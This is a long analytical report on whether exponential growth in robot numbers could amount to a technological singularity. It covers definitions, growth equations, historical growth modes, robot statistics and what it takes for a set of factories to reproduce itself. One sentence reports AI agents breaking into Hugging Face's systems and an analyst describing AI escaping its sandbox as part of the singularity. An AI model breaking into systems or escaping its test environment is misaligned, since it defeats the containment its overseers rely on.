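# The singularity as exponential growth in the number of robots: definitions, conditions and limits

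## What a singularity hypothesis is, and the version about robots

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which some form of technological growth becomes so great that human life cannot go on as before. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* cites an early example from a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, which Stanislaw Ulam described in 1958. Ulam recalled that the ever faster progress of technology gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race".

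Most later writers have had machine intelligence in mind, but a smaller group has focused on physical production. If machines could do all the work of making machines, from mining ore to assembling motors, robots could build factories that build more robots, and their number could double at regular intervals, as bacteria do while food lasts. Given AI good enough to run the machines, the speed of this growth would depend on factories, energy and materials. The AI would not need to become more intelligent for the growth to continue.

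### The three parts of a singularity hypothesis

Writers use "singularity" to mean such different things that a common template is helpful. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) takes one from *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), a collection of essays for and against the idea. In this template, a singularity hypothesis is the claim that a specified quantity will undergo accelerated growth, and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Von Neumann's remark includes the acceleration and the discontinuity but doesn't specify a quantity, so nobody could check it. A forecast of growing smartphone sales includes a quantity and some growth, but no discontinuity.

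The mathematician I. J. Good published the best-known version in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The growing quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and its growth accelerates because the agents improve themselves. The discontinuity comes when they are so far ahead of humans that the human future depends on them. Thorstad reports that one pair of advocates set the minimum for this at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

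In the robot version, the quantity that grows is the number of machines, and it grows because machines make more machines. Eden and colleagues list several quantities that other writers have used, including computations per second for a fixed price and the total output of goods and services. The same chapter begins by dividing singularity hypotheses into two scenarios, superintelligent software and biologically or technologically enhanced humans, and robot factories belong to neither. The robot version still fits the definition, which is the better guide because the two scenarios mainly reflect what the contributors to one volume chose to write about.

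The word "accelerated" is ambiguous, because growth can accelerate in absolute or relative terms. If a stock of 100 robots grows to 200 in one year and to 400 in the next, the number added each year rises from 100 to 200, so absolute growth has accelerated. Relative growth has not, because the stock grew by 100% in both years. Thorstad points out that people usually mean relative growth when they speak of growth rates, so exponential growth accelerates only in the weaker, absolute sense. His definition still includes it. The most common model of an intelligence explosion is hyperbolic growth, which accelerates in both senses: the proportional rate itself keeps rising, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth in robots is therefore a more modest claim, which makes it easier to defend but less clearly a "singularity".

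### Nine meanings of the term

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Writers often combine several of them, and he notes that even Vernor Vinge did this in the 1993 essay that Sandberg credits with coining the term. The first two columns below follow Sandberg's list. The third adds a judgement on whether growth in robot numbers fits each meaning.

| Meaning | What its proponents claim | Does growth in robot numbers fit? |
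|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy with it | Yes |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Only if robot designs improve along the way |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | No |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Something smarter than humans comes into existence | No |
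| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future unpredictable | No: a constant growth rate is easy to project |
| F. Phase transition | Society shifts to a new form of organisation | Possibly, if production stops needing people |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings higher payoffs and more instability, then a crisis | No |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the point where it begins to slow | Only at the end of the exponential phase |
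| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | No: the number of robots stays finite |

A claim about production fits most naturally under meaning A. Sandberg includes there a model of an economy that reinvests all its output in production and therefore grows exponentially. He adds that growth generally remains exponential when households consume part of the output. Meaning F is a useful supplement because accelerating change alone gives little indication of what would break.

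Meaning I, infinite progress, has done the most damage. Sandberg complains that the term "singularity" has led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He says that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. The dismissal does not apply to the robot version, in which the number of robots is finite on every date. The objection that the Earth will run out of room or energy is serious, but it concerns how long the growth could last.

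People still use the word "singularity" loosely, including for things that have nothing to do with robot factories. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes how Singularity University, a teaching organisation, applies it to ordinary business disruptions such as the one digital photography caused. In July 2026, after AI agents had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face, an industry analyst told Fortune (2026) that part of the singularity would be an AI's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test it.

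### Who has put robot production at the centre

Payne's *The Singularity* (2014) is a three-sentence comment on the robotics website Robohub, responding to a *Popular Science* column that counted the AI singularity among the myths of robotics. Payne thought self-replicating factories, in which robots build factories to build more robots, were a "much stronger candidate" for a robotic singularity than AI. Payne expected only resource limits to hold them back, and early investors to become the tycoons of the age. The comment gives no growth rate and doesn't explain how a factory would copy itself, so it shows little more than that the idea was around in 2014.

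Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, later described the loop in more detail in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He supposes that people make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and that those robots then operate the entire supply chain, from digging and refining minerals to driving trucks and running factories. They build more robots, which can build chip plants and data centres. He presents this as a hypothetical and concludes only that the rate of progress would then be "quite different". Robot production is one part of the singularity he describes, alongside other self-reinforcing loops such as AI tools that help researchers build better AI, and he gives no figure for its speed.

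Elon Musk, who has a commercial interest in robots, has been more definite. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Tesla could close the "recursive loop" quickly by having its humanoid robot, Optimus, help build more Optimus robots. But he expected output to follow a stretched S-curve, slow at first because no supply chain for the parts exists yet. Asked how much of the human work in a Tesla factory the next version could do, he guessed 10 to 20 per cent, perhaps more. If robots do a fifth of the work, production still depends on human workers, whose number does not double every few years.

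The first detailed analysis to give the idea its own name is Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), in which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar coined "industrial explosion" for a rapid increase in physical capabilities, driven by robot factories that build more and better robot factories. They expect a whole array of machines, spread over many factories, to make another like it, with some machines making parts for others. They expect no single robot to copy itself. Forethought, a research organisation, published the piece as a rough note and said it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

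"Industrial explosion" is the closest thing to an established term for this kind of growth, but it covers more than exponential growth. Davidson and Hadshar reason that the growth rate of robots would be constant if robot technology stayed the same and resources were not a limit. If robots became twice as easy to make, the growth rate would double. They expect such improvements, so they expect the growth rate to rise. Their last stage involves very small machines that might double in number in days or weeks.

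Binder (2026) makes a stricter version of the argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, published in August 2026. He assumes AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, but no further technology and no superintelligence. He argues that an economy that can manufacture its own workers can grow by making more of them, without new ideas, and estimates that its output could double roughly every year. He measures physical output, of which robots are one part. In his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he contrasts this line of thought, which he associates with Carl Shulman in 2023 and with Davidson and Hadshar, with the view of most economists, who expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best.

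### What "hard exponential growth" could mean

Some people describe the prospect as "hard exponential growth" in the number of robots. The phrase has no settled definition and could mean at least three things.

"Hard" might mean that the growth is exponential in the strict sense, increasing by the same proportion in every equal interval of time, since in everyday speech "exponential" often just means "very fast".

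"Hard" might refer to speed, as in "hard takeoff", which Eden and colleagues use for a singularity that takes a few hours. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI takeoff fast if it happens within minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. By those standards, the growth of a robot population that doubled every year would not count as a hard takeoff, even though no large industry has ever kept up such a pace for long.

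Or it might mean hardware as opposed to software. The economists Trammell and Korinek make this distinction by separating the automation of production, which lets machines replicate themselves, from the automation of research, which lets machines improve themselves. They find that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

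This report adopts the strict reading of exponential growth. The contrast with software adds nothing once the quantity is a number of robots, and "fast" sets no threshold that a forecast could meet or miss. Strict exponential growth is a claim about the shape of a curve, and the speed of growth is a separate empirical question.

### Growth rate and doubling time

Two numbers describe the speed, and each determines the other. The growth rate, g, is the number of robots added per unit of time divided by the number that already exist. The doubling time is how long the stock takes to double. When g is constant,

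doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

Forethought estimates that the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. A stock of 1,000 robots that doubled every six years would have a growth rate of 0.693 / 6, or about 0.116 per year. It would initially grow at a rate of about 116 robots a year, but would gain about 122 over the first year because the stock grows during the year. After twelve years there would be 4,000 robots. If the stock doubled every year instead, the growth rate would be 0.693 per year, and there would be about 4.1 million robots after twelve years.

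People and ordinary factories made the robots counted in the six-year doubling. One doubling doesn't prove that the pace will continue. Even if it continued for decades, it would show only that a growing industry was selling a popular product. The robot version of the singularity hypothesis requires a particular cause of growth as well as exponential growth.

### The robot-growth hypothesis

Stated in full, and under a label chosen for convenience, the claim is this:

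> The robot-growth hypothesis is that (1) the number of robots in the world (2) will grow at a constant proportional rate through many doublings, because robots do the work of making more robots, and (3) this growth will cause a break in human history.

The definition includes "many successive doublings" because short bursts of rapid growth are common. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, less than one and a half doublings. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. In 2025 Forethought put the number of humanoid robots ever produced at under 100,000. Reaching one for every living person would take more than sixteen doublings.

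The constant rate is a simplification. Growth would be faster than the hypothesis predicts if robots became easier to make as their numbers rose, and slower if materials became scarce. A constant rate is still the right place to start, because it shows the effect of reproduction alone.

The break in history is the hardest part to define. An exponential curve has no special point. Altman observes that it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Any break must therefore come from something outside the curve. In what Sandberg calls linear takeover, for example, machine intelligence passes a fixed human level by growing at a steady pace, without accelerating.

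In the robot version of the hypothesis, robots overtake the human workforce. While robots are few, the number of people who can work limits how much an economy can make, but this limit disappears once robots supply most of the labour. Binder warns that a small state with an automated industry could then out-arm a populous one without it, and that governments would no longer need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Whether that would amount to a break in history is partly a matter of judgement, but people could observe the overtaking itself, and its pace would matter to anyone who had to adapt. Going from one robot per hundred workers to one per worker would take about forty years at the recent six-year doubling time, and less than seven if the stock doubled every year.

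## Exponential growth and the faster kinds of growth

The robot-growth hypothesis assumes a constant proportional growth rate. Whether the rate would stay constant depends on how much each extra robot adds to production. One equation covers the main possibilities:

dN/dt = kN^r.

N is the number of robots, dN/dt is the number added per year, k is a positive constant, and the exponent r sets the kind of growth. If the stock of robots doubles, the number added per year rises by a factor of 2^r. Dividing both sides by N gives the proportional growth rate:

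g = kN^(r − 1).

When r is exactly 1, g does not depend on N. Twice as many robots make twice as many new robots, and growth is exponential. When r is below 1, g falls as the stock rises, perhaps because robots compete for the same ore and electricity, and growth is slower than exponential. It is linear when r is 0 and quadratic when r is 1/2. When r is above 1, g rises with the stock, perhaps because a larger industry has learned to build robots with less effort. Growth is then hyperbolic, and N in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

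Growth is exponential only when r is exactly 1, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists call it a "knife-edge solution" for this reason. For robots, though, there is a good case for starting at r = 1. If two populations each grow at the same constant rate, their combined population does too, so exponential growth needs no interaction between the members. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes this point from a 1960 article on human population by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. Two sets of factories that copied themselves in isolation would grow this way. Competing for inputs would lower r, and copying each other's innovations would raise it. Plain copying therefore gives a constant growth rate as long as these effects are weak or cancel out.

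### The date at which the equation blows up

The blow-up date follows from a short calculation. Rearranging the equation as N^(−r) dN = k dt and integrating from an initial stock N0 gives, for any r other than 1,

N^(−(r − 1)) = N0^(−(r − 1)) − (r − 1)kt.

When r is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks steadily with time. The left-hand side is 1 divided by a positive power of N, so it can only reach zero if N is infinite. That happens at

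t* = N0^(−(r − 1)) / ((r − 1)k) = 1 / (g0(r − 1)),

where g0 = kN0^(r − 1) is the growth rate at the start. Mathematicians call t* a finite-time singularity. A higher initial growth rate or a higher exponent brings it closer.

A population of one million robots with an initial growth rate of 0.69 a year would double in about one year if the rate stayed constant. The exponent has little effect at first, but its effect becomes very large later.

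| Exponent | Robots after 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.8 million | 2.9 million | 20 million |
| r = 1 | 2.0 million | 4.0 million | about 1 billion |
| r = 1.5 | 2.3 million | 10.4 million | no value: infinite after about 2.9 years |

With r = 1.5, t* is 1 / (0.69 × 0.5), or about 2.9 years. The stock passes a billion roughly a month before that date and a trillion about a day before it. The first doubling takes 10.2 months, the second 7.2 and the third 5.1. Each doubling is about 29 per cent shorter than the one before, so an infinite number of them fits into 2.9 years. The tenth would take two weeks and the twentieth about ten hours. No factory could build robots that fast, so the equation must stop applying to real robots well before t*.

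Hyperbolic curves have nonetheless fitted some long stretches of history well. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted 2,000 years of world population to one that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In *A world population growth model*, Taagepera (2013) notes that a similar curve matched 1,500 years of data up to 1900 and pointed to an infinite population around 2000. Population growth has slowed instead, to about 1 per cent a year by 2020. Using figures going back to 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated the exponent r for the whole world economy at about 1.55. His preferred model puts the median date of the explosion at 2047. He grants that infinite output would break the laws of physics, and suggests reading the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than its steady recent growth implies. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

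An exponent above 1 in the historical record doesn't directly apply to robots. Roodman attributes that exponent to innovation: a new idea can benefit everyone at once, so increasing technology, labour and capital together raises output more than proportionally. Robots that only copied existing designs would lack that source of acceleration. If they also improved the designs, the historical record would be more relevant.

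### Faster than exponential, but always finite

In the equation with r, anything faster than exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from writing the growth as a power of N. His subject is AI that improves AI, but the mathematics is the same for machines that make machines. He replaces kN^r with a general function f(N), which must stay positive. At a stock of N, the next robot takes about 1/f(N) years to arrive, so adding up all the waits from N0 to infinity gives the time at which the stock becomes infinite:

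t* = ∫ dN / f(N), from N0 to infinity.

There is a singularity if this integral is finite; otherwise, the number of robots is finite on every date. Growing faster than every exponential is a weaker condition, which only requires f(N)/N to rise without limit.

The function kN log N passes the weaker test but fails the stronger one. It produces a double exponential, a curve in which the logarithm of the stock grows exponentially. If the stock again started at a million robots with a growth rate of 0.69 a year, it would reach about 7.7 billion after ten years instead of one billion, and the growth rate would rise to about 1.14 a year. The curve eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord thinks such growth is plausible if, for example, each researcher's contribution increases with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Something similar could happen if robots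 became slightly more productive as their industry grew.

The range of growth rates between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, since squaring the logarithm makes the integral finite. Sandberg reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec found the same boundary in his own models. If Ord had stopped there, he would have treated the double exponential as an interesting footnote, but the range becomes much wider once the equation allows for production time.

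### Generation time

A differential equation treats growth as continuous, as if every new robot could start making others immediately. In practice, each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. For robots, this is the time a set of factories needs to produce its successors, including any construction delay.

If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, however short, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite number of robots, so the total is also finite, however large the gain per round. For example, if f(N) is N², the continuous equation reaches infinity at a finite date, but the version with fixed rounds gives only double exponential growth.

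A singularity therefore requires the generation time to approach zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. He illustrates it with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers develop faster computers and then run on them. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third half a year, and so on, computing speed reaches infinity after four years. The condition is met if the length of the nth round is proportional to 1/n^1.01, but not if it is proportional to 1/n.

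The only other requirement is that the quantity grows without bound, and Ord shows that this growth can be slow from round to round. Adding just 1/n in the nth round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough, but if they don't, even multiplying the quantity by a rapidly rising factor in every round is not.

Doubling time is a poor substitute for generation time here. Factories could always take a year to produce their successors but multiply the stock by 2 in the first year, 4 in the second and 16 in the third, squaring the factor each time. The doubling time would then fall from a year to six months to three months and keep falling towards zero, but the number of robots would still be finite on every date.

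Ord considers it very unlikely that the generation time of AI research could come arbitrarily close to zero. A minimum above zero seems even more likely for robots, because every round involves moving and shaping physical material. He says that at the minimum, if each round multiplied the quantity by a fixed factor, growth would probably settle into an exponential, faster than the original one, until some other limit slowed it. The number of robots could therefore grow faster than exponentially at first and exponentially later, with r = 1 as the result of a physical constraint.

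### Two types of growth explosion

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They note that writers who predict a date for the singularity do not agree on which type they mean.

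Growth at a constant rate is neither of these faster kinds. This is easiest to see in their model of an economy that has automated all production of goods. Output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is their productivity. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and machines never wear out, the stock grows at the rate sA. If technology is fixed, A is constant and growth is exponential, which makes the model close to the robot-growth hypothesis in economists' notation.

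If A keeps rising because people keep making discoveries, the growth rate rises with it and the result is a Type I explosion. The size of the effect depends on the pace of discovery. If sA starts at 0.69 and A grows by 2 per cent a year, there would be about twice as many machines after ten years as with fixed technology, but the growth rate of the stock would take 35 years to double. An exponential would be a fair approximation for the first few years.

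A Type II explosion can occur once machines also do the research. The simplest version is dA/dt = A^(1 + φ), the earlier equation with φ in place of r − 1, and A becomes infinite in finite time whenever φ is above zero. Aghion and colleagues give reasons to doubt that φ is above zero. Evidence that innovation has become harder points to a low value, and an AI that could absorb more knowledge than any person would not increase the number of discoveries left to make. Growth also depends on essential tasks that improve slowly. Computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and economic growth has not accelerated.

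In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish a permanent rise in the growth rate from both types of explosion, and give the Industrial Revolution as an example of such a rise. Strictly exponential growth in robots belongs in the same category.

### "Singularity" as a jump in the growth rate

The robot-growth hypothesis therefore contains no mathematical singularity, however short the doubling time. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* argues that even if the whole Earth suddenly turned into solid uranium-235, a simple exponential could describe the explosion, although the exponent would be very high. The essay also claims that positive feedback loops produce exponentials and never singularities. This is too strong mathematically, because an equation with r above 1 also describes a feedback loop. Ord's argument about generation time gives a better reason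 to expect finite growth from real loops.

One defence of the word "singularity" is that it can mean a jump from one growth rate to a much higher one. The economist Robin Hanson used it in roughly this way in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, to describe an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, which he expected to be more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Nordhaus (2015), in *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, uses it for a similar hypothesis, that economic growth will accelerate sharply once computing and AI cross some boundary. This hypothesis goes further than a single jump, because the pace of improvement keeps rising. Nordhaus tested it and concluded that the Singularity is not near.

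The historical support comes from Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product covering two million years. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. A combination of three exponentials had an average error of 1.7 per cent. Hanson called these three growth modes hunting, farming and industry. Their doubling times were 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, so each later mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

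Hanson explains the jumps by a new sector that grows inside the old economy at its own, faster rate and speeds up overall growth once it dominates. A self-reproducing robot industry would be such a sector. But he adds that fast-growing processes almost always slow down as the size of the total economy limits them. Farming and industry were rare exceptions, so the pattern is no reason to assume that any particular fast-growing industry will be the next one.

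The pattern is also weaker than the close fit suggests, because it includes only two jumps between economic modes and the prehistoric figures are rough reconstructions from population estimates. The 6.3-year doubling time is a projection. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and his model treats the present as the middle of a slow transition. Roodman can fit much the same history with continuous acceleration, which would make the agricultural and industrial revolutions small fluctuations rather than jumps between separate modes.

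Hanson's attempt to project the next growth mode shows that two past jumps are too few for a reliable estimate. His preferred model gave a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, but it also implied that the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A later version of the paper says only that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time of days. The Foresight Institute essay describes such speeds as hard to believe and assumes that the jumps get smaller. It starts from factors of 250 for farming and 60 for industry, divides by four again to get 15, and arrives at a doubling time of one year. This matches Binder's estimate for an automated economy, but the match is weak evidence because the essay calls part of its own reasoning "a shot in the dark".

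The jumps could not continue for ever either. If every mode lasted the same number of doublings and grew a hundred times faster than the last, each would also take a hundredth of the time. All the later modes together would then last about 1 per cent as long as the current one, and the sequence would end in a mathematical singularity even though growth within each mode was exponential. Hanson thinks an infinite series of modes is unreasonable and asks only whether there might be one more.

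The defence works as a definition if its users state the growth rates before and after the rise. How large the rise must be is a matter of convention. The definition works better for total output than for the number of robots. If the doubling time of the world economy fell from 15 years to one, growth would be 15 times as fast, a large change, though smaller than Hanson's earlier jumps. The robot stock already doubles about every six years, so yearly doubling would make its growth only six times as fast. Anyone who calls that a singularity has to justify the term by the robots' effect on the rest of the economy.

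### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

A further difficulty is that growth which will soon stop can look exactly like growth which will not. The standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, comes from adding a ceiling L to the exponential equation:

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/L).

The proportional growth rate is k(1 − N/L). *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) explains that while the stock is small compared with the ceiling, N/L is close to zero and the equation is approximately dN/dt = kN. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the proportional growth rate is only 1 per cent below its maximum.

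Starting again from a million robots, with k = 0.69 and a ceiling of 10 billion, the logistic stock reaches 31.4 million after five years and the exponential stock reaches 31.5 million. The gap is about 0.3 per cent, so only a count of the world's robots with a smaller error than that could reveal it. Raising the ceiling to a trillion shrinks the gap to 0.003 per cent. Five years of data would therefore not be enough to distinguish a ceiling of 10 billion from one of a trillion, or from no ceiling at all, even though the higher ceiling leaves room for almost seven more doublings.

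Extrapolating an exponential from early data can miss a ceiling, but fitting an S-curve can put the ceiling far too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a study that fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data with random noise to measure the uncertainty in the estimated ceilings. It also warns that the fitted curve tends to flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse.

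Even a visible slowdown may not mean that exponential growth has ended. *Predictability* (2020), a study of epidemics, found that infections in its model could slow down and then grow exponentially again at a different rate. A temporary shortage of some part could likewise cause a pause in robot production. A rising growth rate, meanwhile, does not prove that a singularity is coming. In Ord's example, monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent could continue in the same pattern indefinitely without reaching infinity.

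Estimates of how many doublings are possible must therefore come from evidence about energy, materials and space. The growth rate is certain to be limited in the very long run. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually outgrows.

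## What counts as a robot, and what counts as robots reproducing

The number of robots, on which the doubling times given so far are based, depends heavily on which machines the count includes. By one current measure the world's robots double in about eight years, and by another in about six months.

### Counting machines

Industrial robots have the best statistics. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, collects them using the definition of ISO, the international standards body. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) quotes the definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". Typically this is an arm that can be reprogrammed from welding car bodies to stacking boxes. A machine that can only fill bottles is not a robot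 under this definition, and neither is a truck.

IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, reports that the stock of factory robots grew 9 per cent during 2025. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report, gives 5.08 million robots in use and nearly 603,000 installed during the year. The stock a year earlier was about 4.66 million, according to Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade*, so about 190,000 old robots must have dropped out of the count. At 9 per cent a year, the stock doubles in about eight years.

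That is slower than the six-year doubling that Forethought reported in 2025, probably because installations had stopped growing. They exceeded 500,000 in each of the four years to 2024, but IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) shows that the 2024 figure was 2 per cent below the 2022 record. When production is flat, the stock can still rise, but it rises by a similar number each year, which is closer to linear growth than to exponential. If robots were making robots, yearly output would rise in step with the stock. In 2025 installations grew by 11 per cent, slightly faster than the stock, but a single year of growth is weak evidence of a trend.

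The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but estimates of their number differ. For 2025, IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives sales of about 7,000. Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 13,000 from the research firm Omdia. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000, and CGTN's *IDC report* (2026) gives about 18,000.

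Much of the gap comes from definitions. The IFR's 7,000 are full-size machines, taller than 140 cm, for commercial and professional work. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* adds that the IFR leaves out consumer and military models but does not require legs. Size makes a large difference to the count. AgiBot, the largest seller in IDC's count, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, but only 1,300 were full-size.

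Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 also differ by a factor of two. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives one firm's worldwide total of 19,100, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. IDC's figure was nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Chinese industry bodies claim more for China alone, with over 30,000 in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and over 40,000 in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Counterpoint's later total for the first nine months was just over 38,000, according to Ведомости's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

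All the counts that give a growth rate show very fast growth. Counterpoint's rise of nearly 300 per cent means that shipments almost quadrupled in a year, doubling about every six months. The number of humanoids in existence has grown at a similar pace. IDC's figures imply that about 3,000 were shipped in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025, so the 25,000 shipped in early 2026 probably more than doubled the total.

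Few of these robots are used to make things. Counterpoint classes over 60 per cent of the shipments in early 2026 as entertainment, research or the production of training data, and only 18 per cent, or about 4,000 robots, as manufacturing or logistics. The firm behind the 19,100 figure says that industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70 per cent. The two firms may classify the same robots differently, since a humanoid hired out to dance at an event is arguably a commercial application. The IFR's secretary general told Reuters that carmakers were testing single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants.

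Household machines would far outnumber other robots in any count that included them. Companies sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, nearly 57 for every industrial robot installed. They also sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, for jobs such as moving goods and cleaning floors. The IFR bases its service-robot figures on a sample of suppliers that changes every year, and strongly discourages comparing editions.

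| What the count includes | Latest figure | Growth on a year earlier | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 5.08 million, end of 2025 | 9% | about 8 years |
| Industrial robots installed | 603,000 in 2025 | 11% | about 7 years |
| Professional service robots sold | almost 250,000 in 2025 | 24% | about 3 years |
| Consumer robots sold | 34.2 million in 2025 | 37% | about 2 years |
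| Humanoids shipped (Counterpoint) | over 22,000, first half of 2026 | nearly 300% | about 6 months |

The top row is a stock, and the others are yearly or half-yearly flows. A flow can grow much faster or slower than the stock it feeds. Adding 50,000 humanoids a year to the stock of industrial robots would raise the combined total's growth rate by only one percentage point.

### Counting matter moved, or work done

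Robots are a small part of the equipment in a factory. Forethought therefore counts "physical actuators", meaning all the machines that act on matter, including cranes, lathes and excavators. Davidson and Hadshar think that many of these may be humanoid at first, because most existing equipment suits human operators, but that designers will later drop the human shape to gain efficiency. It makes more sense to measure the machines' value or output than their number, since a power drill and a mining truck would each count as one. If the value of the world's machinery grows about as fast as the world economy, it doubles roughly every 15 years, far more slowly than anything in the table.

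The remaining option is to count the human labour that robots could replace. The usual statistic is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* gives 2024 figures of 267 in Western Europe (about one robot for every 37 employees), 204 in North America and 131 in Asia. But a robot that does the work of ten people counts the same as one that does the work of half a person.

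Forethought's rough estimates weight robots by the work they do. A humanoid as dexterous as a person counts as six workers, because it could work day and night (a factor of three) and perform as well as the best workers rather than average ones (a factor of two). No such robot exists yet, and a humanoid used only for entertainment would count as zero factory workers. Measured this way, the robot workforce can grow because there are more robots or because each one does more work. If the number of robots rose by 9 per cent a year and each one did 10 per cent more work every year, the labour they supplied would grow by about 20 per cent a year and double in less than four years.

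Worker-equivalents are the best unit for the robot-growth hypothesis, because it predicts a break in history when machines supply more labour than people. Nobody publishes a count of worker-equivalents, so the number of industrial robots is the best available substitute. Humanoid shipments are a poor substitute for now, because their explosive growth would look the same if none of the robots did any work. Whether robots reproduce is a separate question, which depends on much more than the robots themselves.

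### Reproduction by a set of factories

The picture of one robot building another is misleading, because the builder would need steel, motors and circuit boards that came from somewhere else. What has to copy itself is the whole array of machines that Davidson and Hadshar describe. More exactly:

A set of machines reproduces if its own work produces a second set that can do everything the first can, including producing a third, and the first set keeps working.

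Suppose a workshop contains ten lathes, which can cut the parts for lathes and robot arms, and ten arms, which can assemble both. Neither machine can copy itself, because a lathe can't assemble parts and an arm can't cut metal. Together they can make ten more of each, and the workshop has then reproduced. Twenty more lathes would not be a copy of the workshop, because the new set would have no arms to assemble parts.

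The copy can differ from the original if it can do the same work, so a newer model of lathe is fine. The machines can also be in different buildings and have different owners, so factories on different continents that trade with one another could form one reproducing set. But the machines do have to replace their own losses, because the population shrinks if they wear out before they have produced a full set of successors.

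### Closure

The workshop still needs someone to supply the metal and electricity. Engineers use "closure" to mean the degree to which a set of machines can make everything needed to copy itself, without outside parts or labour. The set might lack four things.

Closure in parts means the set can make every component from raw materials, down to the bearings, seals and lubricants. One missing item is enough to stop production. Energy closure means the set can build and run its own power supply, and expand it as fast as the rest of the set grows.

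A set has closure in control if it needs no people to steer it, notice faults or decide what to make next. This is a weak point today. The IFR notes that most current humanoid applications are specialised and often need a human to operate the robot remotely. A set has closure in information if it holds all the designs and software it needs and can pass them on. Files are easy to copy, but a factory may also depend on know-how that nobody has written down.

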